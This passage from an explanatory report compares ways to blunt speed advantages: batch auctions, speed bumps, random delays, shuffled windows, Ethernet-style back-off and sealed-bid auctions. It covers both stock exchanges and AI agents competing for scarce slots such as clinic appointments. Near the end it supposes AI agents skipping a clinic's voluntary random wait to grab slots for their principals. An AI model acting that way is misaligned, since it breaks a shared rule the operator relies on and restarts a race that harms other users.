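min(n, h × (a + b)) − min(n, h × a)

With nine jobs, one round, and capacities of six and two, the loss is two jobs. The loss falls to zero with six jobs or a second round, and Luna and Haiku completed every job in both cases. When capacity is tight, an operator that can see all pending jobs could assign each one to a server itself. Ezaki and colleagues suggest using a coordinating AI for this and comparing it with a simple scheduling program, but they have not yet tested either.

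## How does batching remove the advantage of being first, and what does it cost?

Batching treats requests that arrive within the same short interval as ties, whatever order they came in. Budish and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the frequent batch auction, in 2013 as a replacement for continuous trading. They suggested holding an auction for each share about once a second, and the version published in 2015 gave a tenth of a second as an example. Large exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange already open and close the trading day with a similar auction, and economists had argued since the 1980s for a few auctions a day instead of continuous trading. The newer proposal was to hold auctions so often that ordinary investors might not notice them.

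### One auction, step by step

During each interval, traders send orders stating how many shares they want to buy or sell and the worst price they would accept. They can change or withdraw an order until the interval ends. The exchange keeps the orders hidden until then, which makes them sealed bids. If it displayed them as they came in, traders would wait until the last instant to see what others had bid, and the quickest to react would have an advantage again.

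Suppose four buyers and three sellers send in orders during one interval.

| Trader | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 100 shares at up to £10.05 | Buys 100 |
| Buyer B | 200 shares at up to £10.02 | Buys 100 |
| Buyer C | 100 shares at up to £10.02 | Buys 50 |
| Buyer D | 100 shares at up to £9.99 | Buys none |
| Seller E | 150 shares at £9.98 or more | Sells 150 |
| Seller F | 100 shares at £10.00 or more | Sells 100 |
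| Seller G | 200 shares at £10.04 or more | Sells none |

When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares traders would buy and sell at each price. At £10.01, buyers want 400 shares but sellers offer only 250. At £10.03, sellers offer 250 but only buyer A would still buy, and it wants 100. Supply and demand meet at £10.02, so every trade takes place at that price. Buyer A pays £10.02 although it would have paid £10.05, and seller E receives £10.02 although it would have taken £9.98.

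Buyer A bid more than the clearing price, so it gets all 100 of its shares. That leaves 150 for B and C, which together asked for 300 at exactly £10.02, so each gets half of what it asked for. Arrival time doesn't affect the split. If the exchange had used arrival time to break the tie, C would have got 100 shares if its order arrived just before B's and none if it arrived just after.

Unfilled orders carry over to the next auction unless traders withdraw them. At each price, the exchange fills orders from earlier intervals before newer ones. This gives traders a reason to leave their orders in place, but it does not start a race, because orders from the same interval rank equally.

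The exchange then publishes the price, the number of shares traded, and the total supply and demand at each price. Each trader learns privately what happened to its own order. Many auctions would end without a trade because every bid was below the lowest asking price. On a sample of days in 2011, JPMorgan's shares did not trade in 38% of one-second intervals, and Google's did not in 73%.

Under proportional sharing, traders can gain by exaggerating how much they want. If C had asked for 200 shares instead of 100, it would have received 75 instead of 50. The risk that more sellers turn up and C has to buy more shares than it wants discourages it from doing this. An agent that could cancel unwanted clinic appointments for free would not face that risk. An appointment also cannot be divided between two people, so a batch of requests for one slot has to be settled by a payment or a random draw.

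### Why a small lead loses its value

Suppose one trader reacts to news 0.1 milliseconds sooner than another and the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. Both orders go into the same auction unless the deadline falls in the 0.1 milliseconds between them. If the news comes at a random moment, the chance of that is

δ / τ = 0.1 / 100 = 1 in 1,000

where δ is the faster trader's lead and τ is the length of the interval. The lead matters only for news that breaks so late in the interval that one trader can still act on it and the other cannot. Budish and colleagues conclude that a lead of δ is worth only δ/τ of what it would be worth under continuous trading.

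In the London races, the median gap between the first winner and the first loser was 46 microseconds. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, that lead would put the two firms in different auctions about once in 2,200 races. The New York to Chicago cable saved 3 milliseconds, which would matter in 3% of cases, or 0.3% with auctions every second. Budish and colleagues estimate that price gaps between two securities tracking the S&P 500 share index were worth about $75 million a year to whoever was fastest. With auctions every second, the cable's lead would earn about $225,000 a year from that pair, while the cable cost $300 million to build.

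The formula only works when the lead is shorter than the interval. If the lead is longer, the faster trader always gets into an earlier auction than its rival. This limit matters for AI agents because their response times differ far more than those of trading firms. In the HFTBench trading test, compression cut the best model's response time by about 0.6 seconds. An auction every 100 milliseconds would not reduce an advantage that large.

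Batching over a longer interval would also give agents time to check their actions. Budish and colleagues point out that checking for errors takes time, so continuous trading gives firms a reason to run less reliable code. If a clinic collected appointment requests for a minute before processing them together, an agent could check its principal's calendar first without losing its place.

### Competing on price

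Batching also makes sniping less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, four rivals react to the same news by racing to buy a share at an outdated price of £10.02 when it is now worth £10.08, a gain of 6p. In a batch auction, the firm that posted the price can cancel its offer at any time before the deadline, so it usually avoids this loss.

Even if the firm fails to cancel its outdated offer, its rivals have all seen the news and have to outbid each other in the auction. A bid of £10.03 loses to one of £10.04, which loses to one of £10.05, and so on up to the share's new value of £10.08. The share sells at that price, so the buyer gains nothing from the news and the firm still receives the full £10.08.

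Once firms lose almost nothing to snipers, competition between firms can narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Firms can also afford to offer more shares at a time. The threat of sniping makes large offers unattractive because a firm that offers 1,000 shares at an outdated price can lose money on all of them, while few investors want to buy that many.

The auction does not protect a firm from traders with private information. If only one trader knows that the share is worth £10.08, no informed rival will bid the price up. Firms that post prices would still need some gap between their buying and selling prices to cover losses to such traders.

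### Waiting for the next price

The most obvious drawback of batching is delay. An order that arrives at a random point in an interval waits half the interval on average, which is 50 milliseconds with ten auctions a second and 2.5 seconds with an auction every five seconds. Prices are also delayed, because no new price appears until the next auction. News that breaks just after an auction can't affect the price until almost a whole interval later.

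In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of trading rules, Aldridge (2026) considers this the main objection to batching. The survey cites Du and Zhu (2017), who calculated how often a market should hold auctions to get shares to the traders who value them most. They found that auctions should be as frequent as the news if it arrives on a schedule, but far more frequent than the news if it arrives unpredictably, as most important news does, because traders otherwise cannot respond promptly.

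This argument is strong against long intervals between auctions but weaker against short ones. Aldridge reports that Du and Zhu found auctions should be much more frequent than news. An interval of a tenth of a second could easily meet that condition. If important news about a share arrived once a minute on average, there would be 600 auctions for every piece of news.

Continuous trading does not keep prices up to date at very short timescales either. Budish and colleagues found that in 2011 the two S&P 500 securities moved almost in step over an hour or a minute. But the median correlation between their returns (1 would mean they moved exactly together) was only 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and 0.007 over 1 millisecond. An auction every 100 milliseconds would therefore delay prices by less than it might seem, because related prices already take time to adjust to each other.

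Waiting until each auction to learn the price can also have benefits. Aldridge describes a 1992 comparison by Madhavan, who found that pooling orders can keep a market going when some traders know so much more than others that continuous trading would break down.

### A lone fast trader

Price competition needs at least two fast traders in the same auction. If only one of the four rivals gets its order in before the deadline, it can bid just enough to take the share at £10.02 and keep the whole 6p. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2016) modelled this problem in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* and found that more frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader arrives in any given auction.

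Suppose each of the four rivals has a 20% chance of getting an order in before the deadline, independently of the others. Among the auctions that at least one rival reaches, 69% have only one rival. If each rival's chance rises to 50%, that figure falls to 27%, and at 90% it is 0.4%. An exchange can raise these chances by holding auctions less often, and traders can raise them by getting faster, which is why Haas and colleagues describe longer intervals and faster trading as substitutes. In a batch market, speed can help investors because it brings more competitors into each auction.

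In Haas and colleagues' model, periodic auctions reduce what fast traders earn from their information compared with continuous trading, though very frequent auctions reduce it less. Haas and colleagues are more cautious in a related paper, *Beyond the Frequency Wall*, which considers fast traders with private information who can snipe an offer if the auction takes place before that information becomes public. Holding auctions less often gives the information time to come out, which makes it cheaper for investors to trade. Beyond a certain interval, however, impatient traders want to trade less, which cancels out any further gain.

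AI agents that share a model could behave differently from the independent rivals in this calculation. If they notice an opening at about the same time, they will tend to arrive in the same batch, so batches with a single bidder will be less common. Nobody has measured this, and copies of one model may run on hardware of very different speeds, which could put them in different batches.

### A ranking that puts batches last

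The most critical recent analysis of batching, *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026), compares three kinds of market in one model. A lit exchange shows traders the waiting orders and fills them in order of price and arrival. A dark pool works the same way but hides the orders until they trade. A batch auction collects orders and treats those at the clearing price equally. Each trader in the model loses something for every moment it waits and can stay out of the market if taking part is not worthwhile.

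Aldridge proves that traders as a group do best in the dark pool and worst in the batch auction under certain conditions, including a moderate flow of traders and limits on how much their valuations of the share differ. Dark pools do better than lit exchanges because traders who can see the queue waste time choosing the right moment to join it. Batch auctions do worst because urgent traders have to wait for the auction, whereas on a lit exchange they can accept a slightly worse price and trade at once. Traders also can't be sure that the auction will fill their orders, so some stay away. In the baseline simulation, 43.6% of potential traders took part in the lit exchange and 39.9% in the batch auction.

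The size of the loss depends heavily on the batch interval. Traders' total benefit, in the model's units, was about 0.250 on the lit exchange, 0.159 (36% lower) with a batch interval of 1, and 0.070 (72% lower) with an interval of 5. With an interval of 0.1, the batch auction did slightly better than the lit exchange. Aldridge calls an interval of 1 a one-second batch but also likens it to the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks, so the simulation gives little idea of how a real interval of a tenth of a second would affect traders' benefit.

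The simulation also leaves out the speed race. Aldridge acknowledges this and says the case for batching depends on whether a smaller race is worth more than the waiting and uncertainty. The ranking is therefore based on an estimate of batching's drawbacks, without the benefit that Budish and colleagues designed it to provide. Dark pools rank first, but the comparison leaves out their main weakness here, which is that they still rank orders by arrival, so hiding the orders does not end the race.

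In her survey, Aldridge presents her own method of matching AI agents to scarce goods as an answer to a problem that earlier designs leave open. Her stake in that method is a reason to look closely at which drawbacks the model includes, though not to doubt the proof.

In the simulation, the batch auction beat the lit exchange when few traders arrived, because collecting orders made it easier for buyers and sellers to find each other. A short wait might also improve matches in booking systems, many of which have long quiet periods, although Aldridge did not model bookings.

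### The evidence from Taiwan

Taiwan has the longest record of batch auctions on a large exchange. From 2010 to 2014, the Taiwan Stock Exchange cut the time between its auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps. It switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Until then, according to the Taipei Times (2020), it was the only major capital market that ran such auctions throughout regular trading.

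*Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) studied the four cuts using several measures of how well prices reflected information, how cheaply people could trade and how stable prices were. It concluded that the shorter intervals improved the market overall, though Aldridge's survey adds that the results for how well prices reflected information were mixed. The study supports 5-second intervals over 25-second ones but cannot show whether continuous trading would be better still.

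The 2020 switch provides a more direct comparison of the two systems, but the results are mixed. According to Aldridge's summary of Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), trading in small and medium-sized companies became cheaper, their prices reflected information better, and their shares earned higher returns than expected. For large companies, the effect on how well prices reflected information was marginal. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

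Continuous trading also brought back the problem that batching is meant to solve. Firms that posted prices lost substantially more to traders who took those prices at moments that were bad for the firms, although other trading costs fell and offset some of the increase. Trading volume rose, but part of the rise was probably sniping, so higher volume after such a change does not necessarily mean that the market is more useful to investors.

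Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents the switch as a clear success, with higher volume, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that earns money by posting prices for others to trade at, so it has a direct interest in how exchanges work. The TRADE, a trading industry publication, reported that the firm saw Taiwan as a unique opportunity to settle a long-standing debate.

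These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different measures. The gap between buying and selling prices covers several costs, so it can narrow even if firms lose more to sniping, as long as their other costs fall by more. Results can also differ between large and small companies in ways that an average across all shares doesn't show, and individual investors can lose even when the market as a whole gains.

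The timing of the switch makes every estimate less certain. Taiwan's shares had lost US$340 billion in value in the two weeks before it, as markets fell around the world at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Sudden price changes create more opportunities for sniping, so losses to snipers could have risen in March 2020 under either system. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing the change in Taiwan with the change over the same period in shares whose trading rules stayed the same, but this works only if the crash affected both groups in the same way.

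Taiwan's rules were close to those that Budish and colleagues proposed, but its interval was five seconds, 50 times as long as their example of a tenth of a second. An order waited 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 50 milliseconds in their example. Five seconds is far longer than an exchange needs to cancel out leads of a few microseconds. The switch is good evidence about the drawbacks of slow batch auctions but much weaker evidence about fast ones.

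The Taiwan result also fits poorly with Aldridge's model, in which batching did the most harm in busy markets and could help in quiet ones. In Taiwan, the shares of smaller companies, which usually trade less, gained most from continuous trading. The comparison is imperfect because the model measures the total benefit to traders, while the Taiwan study measures trading costs and prices. Still, the Taiwan result is a reason not to assume that batching suits every quiet market.

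### Auctions in Europe and in the laboratory

Several European trading venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after European Union rules limited trading in dark pools, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed them in 2019. According to Aldridge's survey, ESMA found that traders had tied 99.9% of their orders to prices set elsewhere. About 80% of trades took place at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous market.

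Most of these auctions therefore copied their price from the continuous market, where the race was still going on, so they are not evidence of how well batching sets prices, though they do show that an auction can attract business without replacing that market. Aldridge notes that this business has kept growing, citing an April 2026 ESMA document that describes a shift from ordinary continuous trading towards auctions and other alternatives between 2022 and 2025.

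Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because the experimenter can change the trading rule and keep everything else the same. In a series of experiments, Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) found that trading cost less under frequent batch auctions than under continuous trading. Wah and Wellman (2016) found the same in computer simulations with programs as the traders. Both studies support the prediction of Budish and colleagues under conditions close to those in their theory, but they leave out some of what a real exchange has to deal with, such as traders who can move to a rival exchange.

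*On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) used data from India's National Stock Exchange and found that auctions a minute apart would also make price crashes less severe. A minute is a long time to wait on a stock exchange, but agents competing for many other resources could easily wait that long.

### Choosing the interval

The interval between batches has to be long compared with the differences in speed between agents, because the value of a lead δ in an interval τ is δ/τ. In share trading in 2014, firms with the latest technology were less than 1 millisecond faster than firms a year or so behind, and random differences among the fastest firms were less than 0.1 milliseconds. An interval of 100 milliseconds is more than 100 times as long as either difference.

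Practical limits can lengthen the interval further. An ordinary laptop could find the clearing price in under 10 milliseconds, even at the rate at which messages arrived during the sudden US market crash of May 2010. Information takes longer to travel between exchanges, since a signal moving at the speed of light needs about 135 milliseconds to go round the world. If exchanges everywhere held their auctions at the same time every half second, traders could see the results of one round from every exchange before bidding in the next.

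Waiting pulls the other way. A rough formula for the total cost per hour is

cost = L × τ/2 + V × δ/τ

Here L is what all the agents making requests in an hour lose for each second they wait, and V is the total value of the prizes they could race for in that hour. The first term is the cost of waiting half an interval on average. The second is the part of the prizes that speed can still win, which is roughly what agents would be willing to spend on it. The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

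τ = √(2 × V × δ / L)

Suppose a booking system releases slots worth 100 in total each hour and receives 50 requests, each losing 0.01 per second of waiting, so L is 0.5. If the faster agents have a lead of 0.6 seconds, about the time compression saved in HFTBench, the best interval is 15.5 seconds.

| Interval | Cost of waiting | Value left to speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 60 | 60.25 |
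| 15.5 seconds | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 0.5 | 30.5 |

If the lead were only 0.1 milliseconds, as it might be between trading firms, and the other figures stayed the same, the best interval would be 0.2 seconds. The interval grows with the square root of the lead, so a lead 6,000 times as long requires an interval only about 77 times as long. The formula ignores price competition within a batch, which favors shorter intervals, and the risk of a lone fast bidder, which favors longer ones. It is most useful for comparing very different settings, such as a stock exchange and a clinic.

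A booking system can also start the batch interval when it announces an opening. A stock exchange can't do this for news because it doesn't control when news arrives, so some always comes just before a deadline. If a clinic announces a cancelled appointment and accepts requests for the next ten minutes, an agent that responds in a tenth of a second and one that takes five seconds are always in the same batch, so the faster agent has no advantage.

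The clinic then has to decide how long to accept requests. Ten minutes is plenty for AI agents that watch the site constantly, but a patient who checks by hand every few hours would usually miss the deadline. The clinic could keep requests open for a day with little harm if the appointment is next week, but not if it is this afternoon. Leaving a server idle while requests collect wastes computing time, but an operator that knows when the server will be free can run the auction beforehand.

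## Can random timing take the value out of speed?

An operator can handle requests one at a time, instead of in batches, and change how long each one waits. Stock exchanges call a deliberate wait a speed bump. The simplest kind delays every request by the same amount and has no effect on who wins. If two agents' requests reach the clinic 40 and 41 milliseconds after it releases a slot, and the clinic holds each for a second, it handles them at 1,040 and 1,041 milliseconds, so the first agent still gets the slot. A delay can make a lead less valuable only if it exempts some messages or varies at random.

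### Delays that spare some messages

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them along a longer physical path. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) points out an exception to this delay, which Aldridge describes as uniform. Some investors use pegged orders, which IEX keeps in line with the best price on other exchanges. When that price moves, IEX updates the pegged orders inside its own system, with no delay. A fast trader who wants to trade against them at the old price has to wait 350 microseconds, and by then their price has usually changed.

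IEX's delay alone does not protect orders at a fixed price, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in the Federal Register (2020). The Commission approved a new type of order to fill this gap. IEX automatically moves these orders to a safer price when a published formula predicts that the market price is about to move against them.

IEX supported its case with data from September 2019. The formula's warning was active for an average of 1.64 seconds a day for each stock, or 0.007% of trading hours, but 33.7% of orders seeking an immediate trade arrived in those moments. Citadel Securities objected that the data did not prove that fast traders were exploiting outdated prices, and said that more than half of its own trading on IEX was on behalf of individual investors.

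*Asymmetric speed bumps* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2019) proposes delaying all orders except cancellations, which could protect every posted price. In the earlier sniping example, if the exchange delays only the purchase orders by 3 milliseconds, the cancellation takes effect first unless it arrives more than 3 milliseconds after the fastest purchase order. This delay is about 65 times the median gap between the first winner and the first loser in the London races, so even a fairly slow firm could usually cancel in time.

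In *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (2020), Baldauf and Mollner argue that such a delay would also encourage research. An investor who has studied a company may buy its shares on several exchanges at once, but the orders arrive at slightly different times. Fast traders can see the first purchase and rush to buy on the other exchanges, profiting from research they did not do. With the delay, firms offering shares on those exchanges can withdraw their offers before the fast traders arrive. Baldauf and Mollner find that frequent batch auctions would have the same benefit, but they prefer the delay because it changes less of how an exchange works.

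Critics say that delaying only some messages is unfair. Baldauf and Mollner reply that the rule depends on the type of message, not on who sent it. They also expect competition to make firms pass much of their savings on to investors through better prices.

The evidence from real exchanges is encouraging but limited. In June 2019 Eurex, a German exchange, began adding a delay of 1 or 3 milliseconds to orders to trade French and German share options at posted prices. Aramian and Comerton-Forde summarize a study of the French options by France's financial regulator. Where the options also traded on a rival exchange, Euronext, trading on Eurex became cheaper and firms offered more at the best prices. Trading conditions on Euronext improved too. For options traded only on Eurex, the posted gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, but the gap traders actually paid did not change significantly.

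Aquis, another European exchange, went further in 2016 by banning firms that trade for themselves from taking posted prices, which is like giving them an infinite delay. One study found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 11%. Aquis later lifted the ban, saying it had eventually slowed trading and left less available to trade.

Exempting cancellations only helps when someone has posted an offer that can go out of date. It could work in a marketplace where AI agents buy from businesses whose prices change during the day, since a business could correct an old price before an agent took it. It would not help at the clinic, where all four agents want the slot and nobody is trying to withdraw it.

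### How much a random delay helps

Suppose one agent's request arrives δ earlier than another's, and the operator adds a separate random delay to each, equally likely to be anything from 0 to D. The slower agent wins only if the faster one's delay is more than δ longer.

To find how often this happens, draw a square with the faster agent's delay along one side and the slower agent's along the other, each running from 0 to D. Every point in the square is equally likely. The points where the slower agent wins form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length D − δ and an area of ½ × (D − δ)². The whole square has an area of D², so the faster agent wins with probability

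1 − ½ × (1 − δ/D)²

An agent with a lead of a tenth of D wins 59.5% of the time, and one with a lead of a hundredth of D wins 51.0%. Only the random part of the delay matters, so D is 2 milliseconds on TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange that delays many orders by between 1 and 3 milliseconds. If every delay in that range is equally likely, a trader with the median London lead of 46 microseconds would win 52.3% of the time instead of nearly always.

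*Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order handling, considers a lead of 1 millisecond and a random delay of up to 2 milliseconds. It puts the faster trader's chance of winning at 75%, but the formula gives 87.5%. Half the time, the faster trader draws a delay of less than 1 millisecond and is certain to win. The rest of the time, the exchange handles the faster trader's order 1 to 2 milliseconds after it arrives and the slower trader's order 1 to 3 milliseconds after that same arrival, so the faster trader wins three-quarters of these races. The paper's figure would be right if each trader were equally likely to win them.

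A random delay leaves some reward for speed because the faster agent is still more likely to win. A short lead δ raises an agent's chance of winning by about δ/D, where D is the maximum delay. If the prize is worth 100, an agent would pay up to about 1 for a lead of a hundredth of D. The operator can reduce this advantage further only by making requests wait longer. To limit an agent with the 0.6-second lead from HFTBench to a 51% chance of winning, D would have to be a minute, and requests would wait 30 seconds on average.

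The lead matters more, relative to an equal chance, when there are more rivals. If N agents compete and one of them is ahead of all the others by δ, it wins with probability

δ/D + (1 − (δ/D)^N)/N

A lead of a tenth of D raises an agent's chance of winning from 25% to 35% when there are four agents, and from 1% to 11% when there are a hundred. With a hundred agents, at least one nearly always draws a delay close to zero, so only agents with very short delays have much chance, and an early arrival helps a lot.

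Random delays do not stop sniping either. If an exchange also delays cancellations at random, the firm that posted an outdated price still has a one in five chance of cancelling it before any of four equally fast snipers trades on it. Slower firms might also start sniping once speed matters less, and with nine snipers the firm's chance would fall to one in ten. *Libra* adds that longer delays leave prices out of date for longer, which exposes even fast firms to sniping.

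### Shuffling requests within a window

An operator can remove more of the advantage by batching the requests that arrive within a window and handling them in random order. With fixed windows of length D, an agent that is faster by δ gets into an earlier window than its rival with probability δ/D. Otherwise both requests fall in the same window, and each agent has an even chance of going first.

The operator can also open the window when the first request arrives. Two requests that arrive close together then always share a window, so the faster agent gains nothing unless its lead is longer than the window.

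| Lead as a share of D | Separate random delays | Fixed windows | Window opened by first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| More than 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*How often the faster of two agents wins.*

Opening the window this way makes requests wait longer. The first request always waits the full D, whereas with random delays or fixed windows it would wait half of D on average. An agent that arrives just after the window closes still misses out, so slow agents have a reason to become fast enough to get in, but no reason to become faster than that.

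Thomson Reuters Matching, a currency market where banks often trade more than $100 billion a day, introduced a window of this kind in June 2016. Finextra's *Thomson Reuters bids to ward off FX predators* had earlier reported a proposal to randomize the order of processing for one currency pair, as part of new rules against abusive high-speed trading. FX Week's *Thomson Reuters publishes Matching rule book* reported that a pilot would start in early 2015. Other currency markets, including ParFX and EBS, adopted random pauses or shuffled short batches.

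Melton, who worked on the design for the market's operator, explains it in *Market Mechanism Refinement on a Continuous Limit Order Book Venue*. Orders that compete for the same thing, such as the best price at which anyone is selling dollars, go into the same group. The first order to arrive starts a 3-millisecond timer. When the timer runs out, the system puts the participants in random order and takes the oldest remaining order from each in turn, repeating the cycle until no orders are left.

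Suppose firm A sends three orders, firm B sends two and firm C sends one, which arrives last. If the draw ranks the firms B, A, C, the system handles one order from each firm in that sequence before handling B's second order. C's order moves from sixth place to third, and a different draw could have put it first.

Several details of the design are meant to prevent tricks. The draw is among participants rather than among orders, so a firm gains nothing by sending copies of an order. A firm that knows when a government will publish economic figures might send a meaningless order just beforehand, so that the timer runs out before slower firms can react. But that order would use up the firm's first turn, and its real order would have to wait until every other firm in the group had taken a turn. Each contested price has its own timer, so a firm can't start the timer on a valuable trade by sending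 an order for something it doesn't care about.

Cancellations skip the wait, for the reason Baldauf and Mollner give. Melton chose 3 milliseconds as the shortest delay that would make up for differences in speed, because a long wait might drive traders to rival markets. He also preferred a timer that starts when an order arrives over auctions held on a fixed timetable. Traders who know when a window will close have a reason to hold back their orders until the last moment, and being fast helps them do that.

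Melton reports that participants received the change well and that the operator had no plans to remove it, but he gives no before-and-after figures for trading costs, spending on speed or who won trades. There is more research on TSX Alpha's random delay. One study found that it made trading harder across the whole market, while another found no effect or a slight improvement. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study can isolate the effect of the delay.

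### Spending on speed in the laboratory

Firms keep their spending on speed private, so Khapko and Zoican (2019) studied it in an experiment in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* They recruited 56 management students at the University of Toronto, most of whom raced in groups of three for a prize of 100 tokens. Each group played four practice rounds, then 28 rounds that counted.

Before each race, every student received 10 or 20 tokens to keep or spend on speed. With no spending, an order took a random time averaging five seconds. Spending every token cut the average to between 0.5 and 2 seconds, depending on the technology available to the group. A computer also tried to cancel the prize, taking five seconds on average, and nobody won if it finished first. The fixed delays lasted one, three or five seconds. The random delays had the same averages, but each student's delay was drawn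 from 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the average.

| Delay | Share of tokens spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Fixed, for everyone | 75.1% |
| Random, for everyone | 71.1% |
| Fixed, sparing the computer | 60.3% |
| Random, sparing the computer | 58.7% |

A fixed delay for everyone did not change spending, as theory predicts. Exempting the computer from the delay cut spending by about a fifth, and each extra two seconds of fixed delay cut it by another 5 percentage points. Students still spent more than half of their tokens because they were also racing each other. Spending was slightly lower when everyone faced a random delay, but the difference could be due to chance.

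The experiment is weak evidence of how well random delays would work on a stock exchange. The students' orders already took a random time to arrive, so an extra random delay changed less than it would in a market where the first to arrive almost always wins. Speed also cost little compared with the prize. In groups with the best technology, if all three students spent everything, each won about 32% of the time. A student who spent nothing while the other two spent everything would have won about 5% of the time. Spending everything was therefore worth about 28 tokens and cost at most 20. A random delay could make speed somewhat less valuable without giving these students a reason to spend less.

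Khapko and Zoican had expected random delays for everyone to increase spending, but the formula behind this prediction cannot be right. When two students and the computer each take five seconds on average and face random delays that also average five seconds, the formula gives each a 53% chance of coming first, which adds up to more than 100%. The error comes from applying a rule for participants whose delay is longer than their rivals' to participants whose delay is shorter.

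A corrected calculation suggests instead that random delays reduce the value of speed. Suppose two students each take two seconds on average, and the operator delays one of them, chosen at random, by an extra two seconds. A small increase in speed then improves a student's chance of winning by about a quarter less than it would with no delay. Khapko and Zoican also cite a model by Aoyagi in which random delays can encourage spending on speed, so the theory is not settled.

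### Random closing times

An operator can also randomize when it stops accepting bids. Suppose an auction for computing time closes at exactly noon and everyone can see the highest bid. As in a batch auction without sealed bids, agents do best to wait until the last instant. An agent that can act in a tenth of a second might bid just before noon, leaving one that needs five seconds no time to reply.

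If an auction closes at a random moment between 11:50 and noon, an agent that waits until one second before noon to bid has only a 1 in 600 chance of finding it still open, so it does better to bid early. Reacting to a rival's bid in 0.1 seconds instead of 5 helps only if the auction closes during the 4.9 seconds between those two reaction times. If the rival bids at 11:50, the chance of that is 0.8%.

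But that chance grows as noon approaches, and reaches 8% if the auction is still open at 11:59. The operator can keep it constant by making the auction equally likely to close in each second, however long it has already been open. If the auction has a 1 in 300 chance of closing each second, it lasts five minutes on average and the faster agent's advantage stays at about 1.6%.

An exchange could also close batches at random times, for example by dividing the day into half-second intervals and holding one auction at a random moment in each. Traders would then have less reason to hold back orders while waiting for news, since they could miss the auction. Being slightly faster would still help when news broke just before the auction.

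Participants also have to trust the operator, because anyone who learned the closing time in advance would have a large advantage. The operator can prevent this by accepting bids until noon, then drawing the closing time and ignoring any bids that arrived after it. Nobody can leak the closing time during bidding because it hasn't been drawn yet, but participants may still want proof that the draw was fair.

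### Delays that agents choose for themselves

Shared communication networks also use random delays, but each device sets its own. On early Ethernet networks, several computers shared one cable, and if two transmitted at once, both messages were lost. Each computer then waited for a random number of short time slots before trying again. It chose 0 or 1 after the first collision and 0 to 3 after the second, with the number of options doubling after each further collision up to a limit. Engineers call this random back-off, and Wi-Fi devices use a similar method to share a radio channel.

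Back-off prevents collisions, but a device that ignores it can gain an advantage. Suppose one of two computers always retries immediately, while the second follows the back-off rule. After the first collision, the second computer picks a wait of 1 half the time, and the first computer's message gets through. If the second picks 0, they collide again, and it then picks from a wider range, with only a one in four chance of 0. The second computer can never go first, because no wait is shorter than 0. If both computers always retry immediately, they collide every time and neither message gets through.

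The clinic would face a similar problem if it asked AI agents to wait a random time of up to ten seconds before requesting a released slot. If all four agents did so, each would have a one in four chance of getting the slot. An agent that skipped the wait would win almost every time, which would probably please its principal. Once the others skipped it too, the speed race would be back. An agent might also unintentionally fail to spread out its requests, as Claude Haiku did when it ignored the random numbers in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment.

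If the clinic instead holds each request for a random time after it arrives, an agent cannot skip the delay, although it could still send copies of its request that each get a new random delay. Voluntary back-off is safer when one organization writes the software for all the agents, because that organization loses nothing when one agent lets another go first. When agents work for rival principals, the operator needs to impose the delay.

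## What do sealed bids and auctions of priority change?

An operator can also let agents compete on price instead of arrival time. As in a batch auction, the operator has to hide the bids until the deadline, or agents will race to react to them. If the clinic gives its cancelled appointment to whoever offers the most by noon and hides every bid until then, a bid sent an hour early is as good as one sent in the last millisecond.

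### Bidding the full value

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the slot is worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to the four principals, and each agent bids its principal's full value. The first agent wins and pays 80, so its principal gains 20. The others pay nothing.

No agent can do better with a different bid, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the first agent bid 90, it would still pay 80. If it bid 70, it would lose a slot worth 100 that it could have had for 80. The second agent would still lose if it bid 90. If it bid 110, it would win but pay 100 for a slot worth 80 to its principal.

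The agents therefore don't need to know anything about each other. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the first agent would have to know that the second would bid 80 to choose its best bid, 81. Principals might then spend money on predicting their rivals' bids instead of on speed.

An agent can lose by bidding its full estimate of a prize's value when the prize is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and four agents estimate its value at 120, 110, 90 and 80. If each bids its estimate, the agent that bid 120 wins, pays the second-highest bid of 110, and loses 10. Economists call this the winner's curse. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) explain in *TimeBoost* that bidders in such an auction should allow for this curse by bidding less than they think the prize is worth.

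### Keeping bids secret

The simplest way to seal bids is for the operator to keep them private, but participants then have to trust the operator. A clinic that read the bids of 100 and 80 could add a false bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 80.

In a commit-and-reveal scheme, not even the operator can read a bid before the deadline. Each agent combines its bid with a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that in practice nobody can turn back into the text. The agent sends only the code before the deadline. Afterwards it sends the bid and the random number, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the bid has not changed. The random number prevents a rival from finding the bid by running every number from 1 to 1,000 through the function and looking for a match. Commitments can also protect ordinary requests from front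 running, where a trader sees someone else's pending request and gets ahead of it. *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) covers this use.

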